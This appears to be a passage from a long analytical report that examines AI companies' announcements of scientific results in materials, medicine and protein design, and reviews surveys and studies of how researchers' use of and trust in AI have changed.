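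In a separate project on liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, experts chose three of 15 top-ranked proposals, and two of the three significantly reduced scarring in laboratory-grown human tissue without general toxicity. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) discusses both this study and the one on gene transfer.

These reports are more informative than the gene-transfer story because they include the tested drugs that failed. But experts picked the candidates from the system's list, so the success rates of three in five and two in three reflect both the system's suggestions and the experts' judgment. To separate the two, the researchers would also have had to test a random selection from the list and some drugs that the experts chose without the system. Many drugs that work on cells in a dish later fail in patients, so the announcement came years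 before anyone could know whether patients would benefit.

### Predicted crystals and a robotic laboratory

A larger dispute of this kind had arisen among chemists a little earlier. In November 2023, under the headline "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning", Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. Merchant and colleagues (2023), who described the work in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, regarded about 380,000 of the crystals as the most stable, meaning that their atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known compounds. Outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

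On the same day, Szymanski and colleagues (2023) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab, a laboratory in which robots mix, heat and analyse powders, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The team used data from Google DeepMind and a public database. Together the two papers suggested that one AI system could invent materials and another could make them.

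In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined Google's list of proposed compounds. They called the approach promising but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known substances. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which would make them impractical for almost any purpose. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the compounds "materials", because in their view a compound becomes a material only when it can do something useful.

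In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined 43 of the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was a new material. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which the atoms are disordered.

Disorder matters because the computer predictions put every element in its own fixed place, while in a real crystal two similar metals often share the same positions at random. If a database contains the disordered version of a compound, the predicted ordered version can look new even though the compound is already known. The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays indicates how atoms are arranged. Ordered and disordered versions can produce similar patterns, and Leeman and colleagues found that the automated analysis was not yet reliable enough to tell them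 apart.

Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did plan and run syntheses for 17 days with little human help. But it does not answer the objection to the count of new materials, which was the part a newspaper could easily put in a headline.

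Two narrower claims remain reasonably well supported after the dispute. GNoME produced a very long list of candidates, some of which chemists have made, and the A-Lab could carry out routine synthesis unattended. Either could be useful to a chemist. GNoME's figure of 2.2 million and the A-Lab's figure of 41 are poor guides to how many new materials the work produced, but only people who knew the older literature and could read a diffraction pattern could have noticed this.

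### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Medical diagnoses are easier to check, because doctors eventually establish what was wrong with many patients. Microsoft used cases with known diagnoses to test its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which language models play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, argue for and against them, and decide which test to order next.

In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's AI system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The comparison used 304 cases and 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The doctors worked without textbooks, colleagues or internet searches, which they could normally use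 for a difficult case.

The peer-reviewed study, published in Science 16 months later on 22 October 2026, included a fairer comparison. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system scored 83% on the journal's cases, against 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, also reports that physicians without reference materials scored 22%. The system was therefore nearly four times as accurate as physicians without these materials, but 2.3 times as accurate as those with them.

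Each case began with a short description of the patient. The physician or the AI then asked questions and ordered tests, receiving the findings one at a time before committing to a diagnosis. In the version Microsoft described in 2025, a language model had access to the full case file and released only what the participant asked for. This is more demanding than a multiple-choice exam because the participant has to think of the right question, but it leaves out parts of a real consultation. Participants did not examine a patient, see for themselves that she was short of breath, or have to decide while a test result was still days away.

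The journal publishes these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Every one ends in a diagnosis, often a rare one, so a system that tends to suggest rare diseases is penalized little for it. In a clinic, the same tendency might send many people with ordinary headaches for unnecessary scans. Microsoft partly addressed this with a second set of cases from American emergency departments, which are more like the cases most doctors see. The system scored 80% on these and the physicians 47%, a smaller gap than on the journal's cases but still a large one.

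The physicians in the study were generalists. As 박 notes, TechCrunch objected that in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle the hardest cases. This is a good objection to any claim that the AI outperforms the best medical care, but a weaker one to the claim that it could help general practitioners, who are often the first to see a patient with a rare disease and have to decide where to send them. To test the second claim, Microsoft would need to compare generalists who use the system with generalists who don't. The published percentages come from the system and the physicians each working alone.

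Another missing comparison is between Microsoft's system and the same underlying model working alone on the same cases. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, a physician's commentary, accepts that the panel arrangement raises accuracy but notes that the underlying models "still do the heavy lifting". A hospital deciding whether to buy the system should therefore ask for this comparison. The difference might justify the price, but it can't be worked out from the 83% and 36% figures.

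The study also assigned a cost to every test that a participant ordered. The AI chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). So far, these savings are only simulated. The results also do not establish effects on patients' health, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, nevertheless called the simulated results an important step towards medical superintelligence, and the company put that phrase in the titles of both announcements.

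### Reading OpenAI's protein announcement

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. A biologist judging it needs to know what the laboratory measured, who took the measurements, what OpenAI compared the result with, and what the figures imply for a new design project.

The central experiment tested minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in this way. In a binding test, technicians make the designed protein, bring it into contact with its target and measure whether the two stick. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that the laboratory tested 322 designs for five human proteins and found evidence of binding for 35, or 10.9%.

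Such a medicine must stick to its target, but that is far from enough. One of the five targets, PD-L1, is a protein that tumours use to switch off immune cells. A binder could attach to PD-L1 and leave it working normally, let go too quickly to have any effect, or stick to healthy proteins as well. OpenAI published no figures for the designs' binding strength, potency or toxicity. It called the work a proof of concept and said its next steps included testing what the proteins do after binding.

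The title uses the word "intrinsic", but specialised models did much of the design and filtering in this experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, and a program called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids. Two other specialised models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, then predicted which candidates were worth making. The 322 designs had already passed this filtering, so 10.9% is the success rate of the whole process, not of GPT-6.2's proposals alone.

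Biohub, the research organisation that released ESMFold2, reports that researchers also used it to design binders against five targets important in cancer and immunology. Used as a filter, such a model can find useful designs even in a mediocre set of proposals.

A second group of experiments reversed this division of work: OpenAI's models received a known structure and wrote a new amino-acid sequence for it. In one test, 128 of 182 redesigned antibody fragments (70%) still bound their target, and in another, 179 of 272 (66%) did. These rates are much higher than 10.9%, but the task was easier because each design started from a protein that already worked. As Faisal describes the experiments, no GPT model supplied both the shape and the sequence of a new binder in either group.

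OpenAI's report does not directly compare GPT-6.2 with the method that a protein designer would otherwise use. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates protein shapes. The contrast is suggestive, but the two figures come from different targets, laboratories and years. OpenAI could have tested what GPT-6.2 adds by having RFdiffusion propose shapes for the same five proteins and keeping every other step the same.

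Even winning that contest would have had limited value by November, because better specialised tools existed. In October, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced an open-source model that surpasses its predecessors.

OpenAI compared its models with RFdiffusion in computer tests. On MotifBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can design a protein around a specified feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But GPT-6.2, which produced the designs tested in the laboratory, scored slightly below RFdiffusion on three-dimensional design. In an earlier post about its work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI wrote that computer tests are "often of limited value" for protein models, because better scores may not mean a model is more useful in the real world.

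The test structures in these benchmarks were also public, so models may have seen them in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that some scores may partly reflect memorisation. An outside experiment, *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026), gave models the beginning of little-studied proteins and asked them to predict the next amino acid. The latest Claude models could do it, while GPT-6.2 showed no sign of having trained on protein sequences in bulk. This offers limited reassurance, because PD-L1 and the other four targets are not obscure, and a model could have learned a good deal about how to bind them from ordinary papers.

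Onava, a protein company, made the designs and ran the binding tests as OpenAI's partner. The lab testing is a strength because its measurements don't depend on how plausible an explanation sounds. But OpenAI chose the targets and decided when to publish, so the result is a demonstration rather than an independent assessment.

The 10.9% average also combines very different results for different targets. Of the 35 binders, 18 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. If the laboratory tested about 64 designs for each target, the success rate was roughly 28% for IL-17A and 1.6% for TrkA. At those rates, a biologist who ordered 30 designs would almost certainly get at least one binder for a protein like IL-17A, but would have only about a 38% chance for one like TrkA. The biologist can't tell from the average which of the two their own protein resembles, and a single positive result for TrkA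 would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

In August, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) described in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* how Anthropic had Claude run a whole protein design campaign. Guided by a long set of written instructions, Claude chose and ran the specialised programs that protein designers already use, rather than proposing shapes from its own knowledge. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound to their targets.

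| | OpenAI's minibinder experiment | Anthropic's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the shapes | GPT-6.2 | Specialised models that Claude operated |
| Who made and tested the designs | Onava | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience |
| Designs that bound | 35 of 322 (10.9%) | 354 of 1,320 (26.8%) |
| Targets with at least one binder | 5 of 5 | 14 of 15 |

The two companies gave their models different tasks on different targets, so the table does not show that Claude is the better protein designer. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude's contribution was to coordinate the specialised tools. He praises Anthropic for releasing the instructions and the experimental data, but he also says the work took 12,500 hours on H100 AI chips and laboratory tests that probably cost more than $100,000.

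Anthropic's figures need the same care as OpenAI's. The 14 successes out of 15 come from an average of 88 designs per target, but Claude was asked for only 30 in each run, so a laboratory that does only one run should expect to fail somewhat more often. Some of Anthropic's targets came from public design competitions, and pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Claude improved on many of the competition results. Anthropic's campaign therefore has a human comparison that OpenAI's lacks, though competitors may have had far less computing power.

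OpenAI's experiment gives researchers who want a binder now a reason to try describing the desired shape to GPT-6.2 in plain language, then running its proposals through the same specialised programs. Nothing in it suggests that laboratories already using RFdiffusion successfully should stop. A laboratory without a protein designer may find Anthropic's published instructions more immediately useful, if it can pay for the chips and the tests. Both approaches still require testing whether the protein does anything after it binds to its target.

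## What is known about the effect on trust and use

AI companies publicise their models' results in mathematics, protein science and medical diagnosis partly so that researchers will think better of the models and use them more. Since 2024, publishers, professional associations and AI companies have collected more than 20,000 survey responses from researchers about AI. Many more researchers now use AI, but a large share of them don't consider it trustworthy. The surveys can't show how much of the increase in use is due to promotion, because over the same few years models improved, free accounts became available and colleagues became enthusiastic about AI.

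### Use has grown faster than trust

The academic publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025, and Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”* compares the results with those from 2024. The share of researchers who used AI at all rose from 57% to 84%, and the share who used it for research and publishing tasks rose from 45% to 62%. Concern about inaccuracies and hallucinations (content that a model invents) also rose, from 51% to 64%. In 2024 researchers believed that AI already outperformed people in more than half of the uses Wiley asked about, but in 2025 they believed this of less than a third.

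Wiley attributes the fall to experience correcting inflated expectations. This is plausible. Worse tools cannot explain the fall, because the models had improved in the meantime, and respondents were not unhappy with AI, since 85% said it had made them more efficient. But unless the same people answered both times, some of the change may come from who replied, because an early survey about AI probably attracts more enthusiasts than a later one. The 2024 figure of 45% also came from only the first 1,043 respondents, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*, although nearly 5,000 people eventually took part.

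Elsevier, another publisher, asked researchers directly about trust. Its announcement, *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers* (2025), reports that 58% used AI in their work, up from 37% in 2024. Only 22% thought AI tools were trustworthy, and 39% called them unreliable. If everyone answered both questions, at least 36% of the researchers were using AI at work without calling it trustworthy. More respondents thought companies had developed AI tools unethically (38%) than ethically (23%), though this result is more about trust in developers than in the tools.

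An earlier survey suggests that such doubts affect which tools researchers say they want. *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 816 people who had published at least one paper, and 81% had used language models in their research. Respondents used the models most often to look for information and edit text, and least often to analyse or generate data. Overall, they preferred models from non-profit or open-source organisations to those from companies. But such preferences don't seem to have stopped researchers from using commercial products, since 80% of Wiley's respondents a year later used mainstream tools like ChatGPT.

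Surveys from 2026 also show high use, although the figure depends on what counts as use. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,260 social scientists conducted in February and March. Of these, 81% had used AI to help with research, but only 20% regularly used coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own. Regular use of coding agents was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. 70% of respondents gave AI a higher rating for helping social scientists write publishable papers than for improving the social sciences.

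PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* reports the results of a survey, conducted in April and May, of 322 members of an American association for public policy research. In the previous year, 84% had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis. Only a fifth felt very confident about using AI effectively, and 80% said concerns about accuracy, reliability or usefulness kept them from using it more.

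Several larger surveys appeared in the second half of the year. HSE University in Russia surveyed about 1,200 scientists and found that 85% used AI, according to Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026). *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现* (冯, 2026) describes a report by Springer Nature, Fudan University and a Shanghai research institute, which drew on more than 10,400 responses worldwide. Nearly half of the respondents often used AI to gather information and edit text. Almost two thirds were satisfied with AI for finding material, but respondents still worried about the accuracy of its recommendations. In September, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study led by Google, reported that nearly half of the more than 600 scientists surveyed used AI every day. The scientists estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, but said they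 also spent substantial time verifying its output.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Use of AI | Trust or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Published 2024 | 816 published authors | 81% in research | Preferred non-profit and open-source models |
| Wiley | August 2025 | 2,430 researchers | 84% at all, 62% for research tasks | 64% worried about inaccuracies and invented content |
| Elsevier | August–September 2025 | About 3,200 researchers | 58% at work | 22% called AI tools trustworthy, 39% unreliable |
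| Anthropic | February–March 2026 | 1,260 social scientists | 81% in research, 20% regularly used coding agents | 70% expected more benefit for output than for their field |
| Policy researchers | April–May 2026 | 322 association members | 84% in the past year | 80% held back by doubts about accuracy or usefulness |
| HSE University | Reported July 2026 | About 1,200 scientists | 85% | No figure reported |
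| Springer Nature and Fudan | Reported July 2026 | More than 10,400 responses | Nearly 50% often, for information and editing | Continuing worry about accuracy |
| Google | Reported September 2026 | More than 600 scientists | Nearly half every day | Substantial time spent verifying output |

### Why the percentages differ

These percentages are not comparable enough to show a trend, so Elsevier's 58% in 2025 does not mean that use had fallen from 81% in 2024. *Researcher of the Future*, a summary of the full Elsevier report, states that 84% of researchers in the same 2025 survey had used AI tools for some purpose. A researcher who had only asked a chatbot for a recipe would count towards the 84% but not the 58%.

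The surveys also reached different people. Elsevier invited researchers by email and weighted the answers by region. Anthropic recruited social scientists for a study that offered access to its paid product, and it acknowledges that this probably attracted people curious about AI. Such self-selection can greatly change a result. If half of all researchers used AI, and users were three times as likely as non-users to answer a survey about it, three quarters of the replies would come from users.

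Surveys and records of actual use can give very different adoption rates. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, a summary of research on publicly visible use of Anthropic's coding agent, reports adoption of between about 1.4% and 3.4%, depending on the field. Rates for economists and other social scientists were among the highest. In Anthropic's survey, 39% of economists regularly used a coding agent, and most people who used one used Claude Code. The public figure excludes everyone who keeps their code private, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond to the survey, so the true rate is likely somewhere in between.

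An AI company that sponsors a study would like to hear that its product saves time, while a publisher that sells its own research tools might prefer to hear that people use ChatGPT but want something more reliable. Yet both kinds of sponsor report widespread use and persistent doubts about accuracy, which makes that combination more believable than any single percentage. The evidence that trust is falling is more limited, because it comes mainly from Wiley's comparison of two years.

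Some researchers also trust AI more than they probably should. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature how much they trusted its summaries without human checking. About 30% gave a low rating and 35% a high one. Among the 40 who described themselves as researchers, 30% gave a high rating. The average rating was near the middle of the scale, even though some people would check every line and others might check nothing.

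### How researchers decide what to rely on

Researchers can sensibly use a tool they don't trust if its output is easy to check. Suppose a literature search takes two hours by hand, and a model produces a list of 20 papers in five minutes. If looking up each paper takes a minute, the researcher can remove every invented reference and still save an hour and a half. But finding a mistake in a long proof can take longer than writing a new one.

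Gautam and Choi (2026) observed this checking in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*. They asked 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, to think aloud while exploring the literature near their own subject. Participants began with an AI tool of their choice, then used Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citations, and Elicit, which summarises papers and answers questions about them.

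Eleven of the 15 participants had to keep rebuilding their trust by checking, and a good answer to one question did not settle whether to believe the next. A neuroscience student described a reference that was probably real but irrelevant to her question. Ten participants used AI only for low-stakes tasks, such as getting an overview of a topic, and did the central work themselves. Seven complained that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed, which made it harder to know what to check.

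All 15 participants also used social cues to judge the papers that the tools found. They were more willing to believe a paper if they knew the author's earlier work, and otherwise looked at cues such as the journal and the number of citations. A respected scientist's praise for a model might also make researchers more willing to trust it, although the study did not test this. The sample is small, and people may check more carefully when someone is watching.

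*The Social Proof* reports interviews with 30 mathematicians, from doctoral students to emeritus professors, conducted mostly in 2025. The interviewer, a mathematician who had grown tired of dramatic claims about AI, wanted to know what the tools changed in practice. He started with ordinary work, asking people to describe the last time they began a new problem, and raised AI only towards the end. This order makes it less likely that they were just repeating opinions from the news.

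During the year, he noticed that hostility towards AI had softened into practical acceptance. Mathematicians were giving models technical lemmas (minor steps in a larger proof), diagrams, short programs and the typesetting of handwritten notes. Thomas Bitoun, a mathematician in Shanghai, had asked experts for the source of a conjecture without success. Google's Gemini found it, but the same response included another reference that did not exist. Thomas Leblé, a mathematician in Paris, complained that every small correction made a chatbot generate new text that he had to check again.

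The interviewer was developing a benchmark of technical lemmas, so he had a reason to find such lemmas important. Still, these mathematicians became more willing to use AI in the year that OpenAI's mistaken post about ten Erdős problems embarrassed the company. They gave examples of tasks the tools had done for them. If publicity influenced them, it may have been by persuading them to try a tool, and they then decided from their own experience whether to keep using it.

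### What else could explain the rise

A biologist who started using ChatGPT in August 2025 might have seen OpenAI's olympiad announcement the month before. She might also have heard that the latest model was better at statistics, found it was free, watched a colleague use it, or worried that competitors were already using it.

Better models are the simplest explanation for a rise in researchers' use of AI. Their effect is hard to separate from that of publicity because companies make their biggest announcements when they have a better model. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that AI had gone from occasional use on isolated mathematical problems to more regular use within six months. During those months the company had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and released stronger models, so any rise in use could have come from publicity about the result or from the better models.

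Price also affects which tools researchers use. In Wiley's survey, 70% of researchers used a freely accessible tool, including some who also had access to a paid one. 冯 reports that only 11% of researchers in the Springer Nature survey said an institution helped pay for their main AI tool. The others used free tools or paid for their own.

Researchers often learn to use AI from colleagues. Among the policy researchers, who could give several answers, 80% said they had taught themselves, 43% had learned from colleagues, and only 16% had received training from an employer or university. *The Social Proof* describes a conference where many people in the audience were quietly consulting AI tools, presumably on screens that the people behind them could see.

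In a poll by the journal Nature, almost half of the scientists who responded felt broadly negative towards AI tools, but many felt pressure to use them in case they were left behind (*Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO, Nature poll reveals*, 2026). If this fear of being left behind is common, it would help to explain how use can rise without trust rising too.

Promotion could also act through any of these other causes. Kevin Weil predicted that scientists who did not use AI heavily would soon be missing an opportunity, which could make a reader anxious without making the tool seem more reliable. A video about Terence Tao might persuade one person in a department, who then introduces the tool to her colleagues. In a survey, they would truthfully say they had learned about it from her, and their answers would not show the video's influence.

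The best hint that a tool's fame affects its use comes from Wiley's survey. On average, 11% of respondents recognised each of the specialised AI research tools in the survey, and 25% used an AI research assistant, compared with 80% who used mainstream tools such as ChatGPT. But ChatGPT is also free, general and easy to start using, and most of its fame probably comes from its everyday uses, so the comparison doesn't show that announcements about science led scientists to use it.

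Differences between countries are another reason for caution about attributing researchers' confidence in AI to publicity. Elsevier found that 60% of researchers in China thought AI could improve the quality of their work, compared with 22% in the United States and 17% in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so their publicity is unlikely to be the main reason for confidence there. However, Chinese developers also advertise, and the effect of their advertising on researchers is just as uncertain.

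### Giving scientists free access

Companies also promote their models by letting scientists use them. In February 2025, OpenAI and nine US national laboratories held a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam", where about a thousand scientists spent a day trying AI models, including Anthropic's, on problems from their own fields. Scientists learn more from trying a model on their own problems than from an advertisement, but a day is too short to find out whether the model will change how they work.

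On 29 July 2026, OpenAI offered free access to its most advanced released models to 10,000 researchers that summer, with plans to reach 100,000 through 2027 (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). Each successful applicant could invite four collaborators from the same institution. The programme also includes training, and by default OpenAI does not train its models on participants' data. It is part of OpenAI's commitment of more than $250 million to outside research.

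By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, which could have filled up to 65,000 places, and it chose the first group by lottery. In November it doubled the planned total to 200,000, according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. The new round offered ChatGPT Plus, a standard paid plan, to 50,000 applicants and up to two collaborators each, on a first-come, first-served basis. About 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by then, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026).

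The programme can benefit researchers who could not otherwise afford the best models. OpenAI gains future customers, advice on its products and new success stories, since it plans to create opportunities for participants to share how they use AI. The invitations combine free access with a colleague's example, so it would be unclear which of the two had caused even a large increase in participants' use.

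### What the companies' own figures show

OpenAI publishes figures on scientists' use of ChatGPT, and its own records are a good source for them. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (January 2026) reported that about 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced topics in science and mathematics. They sent nearly 8.4 million messages a week, up 47% from 5.7 million in early 2025.

A message counted as advanced if it was oriented towards research and needed graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer well. This classification does not describe the person who sent the message. Users sent an average of about six or seven advanced messages a week each. Finding out whether publicity about science had any special effect would also require comparing the 47% growth with the growth of ChatGPT as a whole.

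When OpenAI launched the free programme six months later, it gave the same two figures, 1.3 million people and 8.4 million messages, under a heading about AI accelerating research. Either use had hardly changed since January or the company had reused its old numbers, so the figures are not evidence of growth during 2026.

A more detailed study appeared in November. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in the free programme. All three authors were working for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. An automatic system sorted the messages by topic. This protected the scientists' privacy, but it meant the authors could not read the messages to check the sorting. On average, 28% of a scientist's research messages were for reading and learning, and 27% were for writing and communication. About two thirds of the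 scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas.

The records also contain signs of the checking that Gautam and Choi saw. On average, scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. The records are better evidence of checking than survey answers because they show what people did, but they don't include checks made elsewhere, such as in a textbook or by running an experiment.

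The study's most quotable result is much weaker, because it consists of forecasts by people who had applied for free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI also surveyed about 250 of the scientists, and 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) says the survey asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and to say when it would happen with AI.

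The same group estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that about 45% said the time they spent checking and correcting AI's answers limited its value. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the speed estimates because people judge their own productivity poorly, and AI enthusiasts judge theirs even worse. METR's trials with programmers give some support to the first of these reasons.

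### Experiments on what people believe

No published experiment appears to have shown researchers a company's announcement or a famous scientist's endorsement and then measured whether they trusted or used the model more. The closest studies vary something else. *Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research*, by Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues, surveyed 284 social scientists and randomly varied whether the questions used the term "AI". This can show whether the label affects opinions, but a label is very different from an advertising campaign. Anthropic is running an experiment that gives randomly chosen social scientists access to Claude Code. Its results should show how access affects their output, but everyone in the study had already responded to an offer of access.

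Experiments with the general public suggest that the way an AI is described can affect how much people trust it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told people different things about a chatbot's motives, then let them all talk to the same chatbot. Those who believed it had caring motives found it more trustworthy and thought it performed better. But a chemist can test a model against facts she already knows, so a description might affect her less, or for a shorter time.

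Medicine offers more evidence because drug companies have marketed to experts for much longer than AI companies have. In a study from the 1950s and 1960s, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel followed doctors in four Illinois towns as they began to prescribe tetracycline, then a new antibiotic. They concluded that doctors had influenced one another and that the drug had spread through networks of colleagues and friends.

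In *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalyzed the data and included the amount of advertising for the drug, which the original analysis had left out. Once they took marketing into account, the evidence that doctors had influenced one another disappeared. Advertisements reach many doctors at about the same time, so a doctor often starts prescribing a drug shortly after her colleagues do. An analysis that includes the colleagues but omits the advertisements attributes the effect of the advertising to the colleagues.

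A survey found that 43% of policy researchers learned about AI from colleagues, but it did not measure what publicity those colleagues had seen, so it could mislead in a similar way. Researchers' influence on one another may still be real, because they do show each other how to write prompts and spot errors. Doctors had little need to ask anyone how to use tetracycline, which resembled antibiotics they already knew. AI models also change every few months, whereas tetracycline stayed the same throughout the campaign.

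For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied whether each trial had a strong, medium or weak design, and whether the summary listed its funder as a drug company, listed it as the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), or didn't mention a funder.

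The doctors recognised the better trials, but when a company had paid for a trial, they rated its methods as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug, even when the design was strong. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after a government-funded one. If 50% of doctors would have been willing to prescribe a drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would have been willing after an otherwise identical company-funded trial.

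Researchers may similarly discount AI companies' announcements, even correct ones. A mathematician who distrusts OpenAI might ignore a useful proof technique because it first appeared in a press release. Researchers should discount a result less when they can check it directly, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and might discount a claim about an internal model more. The doctors also reported only what they would prescribe, not what they actually prescribed. A researcher could lose faith in OpenAI, or even join the calls to stop working with it, and still use ChatGPT for a tedious calculation.

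The medical studies give reason to expect that marketing can increase use among experts, and that knowing about a company's involvement can make those experts more sceptical. Both effects could occur at once, which would fit the surveys of AI use. But the surveys would also fit if researchers ignored the marketing and found the tools useful but somewhat unreliable.

### A study that could find out

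A useful experiment would vary only the promotion that researchers see. An independent team could recruit them through scientific societies, inviting them to a study of research software without mentioning AI. Everyone would get a free account with the same model version for six months, so neither price nor improvements in the model could explain a difference between groups.

Before opening the account, one group would read a plain list of the model's functions, another would watch a testimonial from a well-known scientist in their field, and a third would read an announcement of a solved research problem. The fourth would read the same announcement plus the number of failed attempts, the amount of computing power used and the company's role. The team should assign whole departments to a group, because otherwise someone who had watched the testimonial could describe it to a colleague in the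 list group.

The questions should separate trust in the tool from trust in its developer. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a study of how people develop research ideas with AI, asked participants before and after the work to rate their trust in the AI's suggestions for research design from 1 to 5. The team could use that question and add one about whether participants believed the company's claims. It could then give everyone a task in which the model's answer contained a planted mistake, and see who noticed. With participants' permission, the team could use account records to measure how often they used the model and for what, and a short monthly survey to track their use of competing products.

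The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of the group that read the plain list became regular users, and the team wanted an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 50% in another group. If it assigned people individually, it would need about 390 in each of the four groups, or 1,560 in all. That is fewer than the number of scientists whose messages OpenAI analysed in November. Assigning whole departments would require more people, because colleagues tend to behave alike.

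OpenAI's August lottery offers a cheaper way to study free access on its own. Chance decided which eligible applicants got in, so winners and losers should have been similar at the start. If every winner used all five places, about 2,000 of the 13,000 applications succeeded. A team that followed both groups could compare their later use, trust and research output.

The comparison would have to be quick, because OpenAI promised to email eligible people on the waiting list before the next round opened in November. Some people who lost the lottery presumably paid for an account or used a competitor's model in the meantime, which would make free access look less effective than it was. Everyone in the lottery already wanted ChatGPT, so the results would be weak evidence about people who had never considered it. OpenAI would also have to share its list of applicants, preferably under an agreement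 that let someone else do the analysis and decide whether to publish it.

A simpler study, modeled on the medical experiment, could be done within weeks. Mathematicians would read a short account of a new result, randomly attributed to an AI company, a university or no institution, and say how confident they were in it and whether they would spend an afternoon on the proof. Only some versions would mention a formal, machine-checked proof. The answers would show whether mathematicians still trust a company's result less when it has been machine-checked, at least going by what they say they would do.

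## How mathematicians answered the publicity, and the rules they proposed

Mathematicians answered the publicity without waiting for such experiments. Between June and October 2026, they produced two declarations, a set of rules for releasing AI-generated results, and a call to stop working with OpenAI. Most of those involved disliked how companies announced results, but they disagreed about whether to persuade the companies, regulate them or avoid them.

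### The Leiden Declaration

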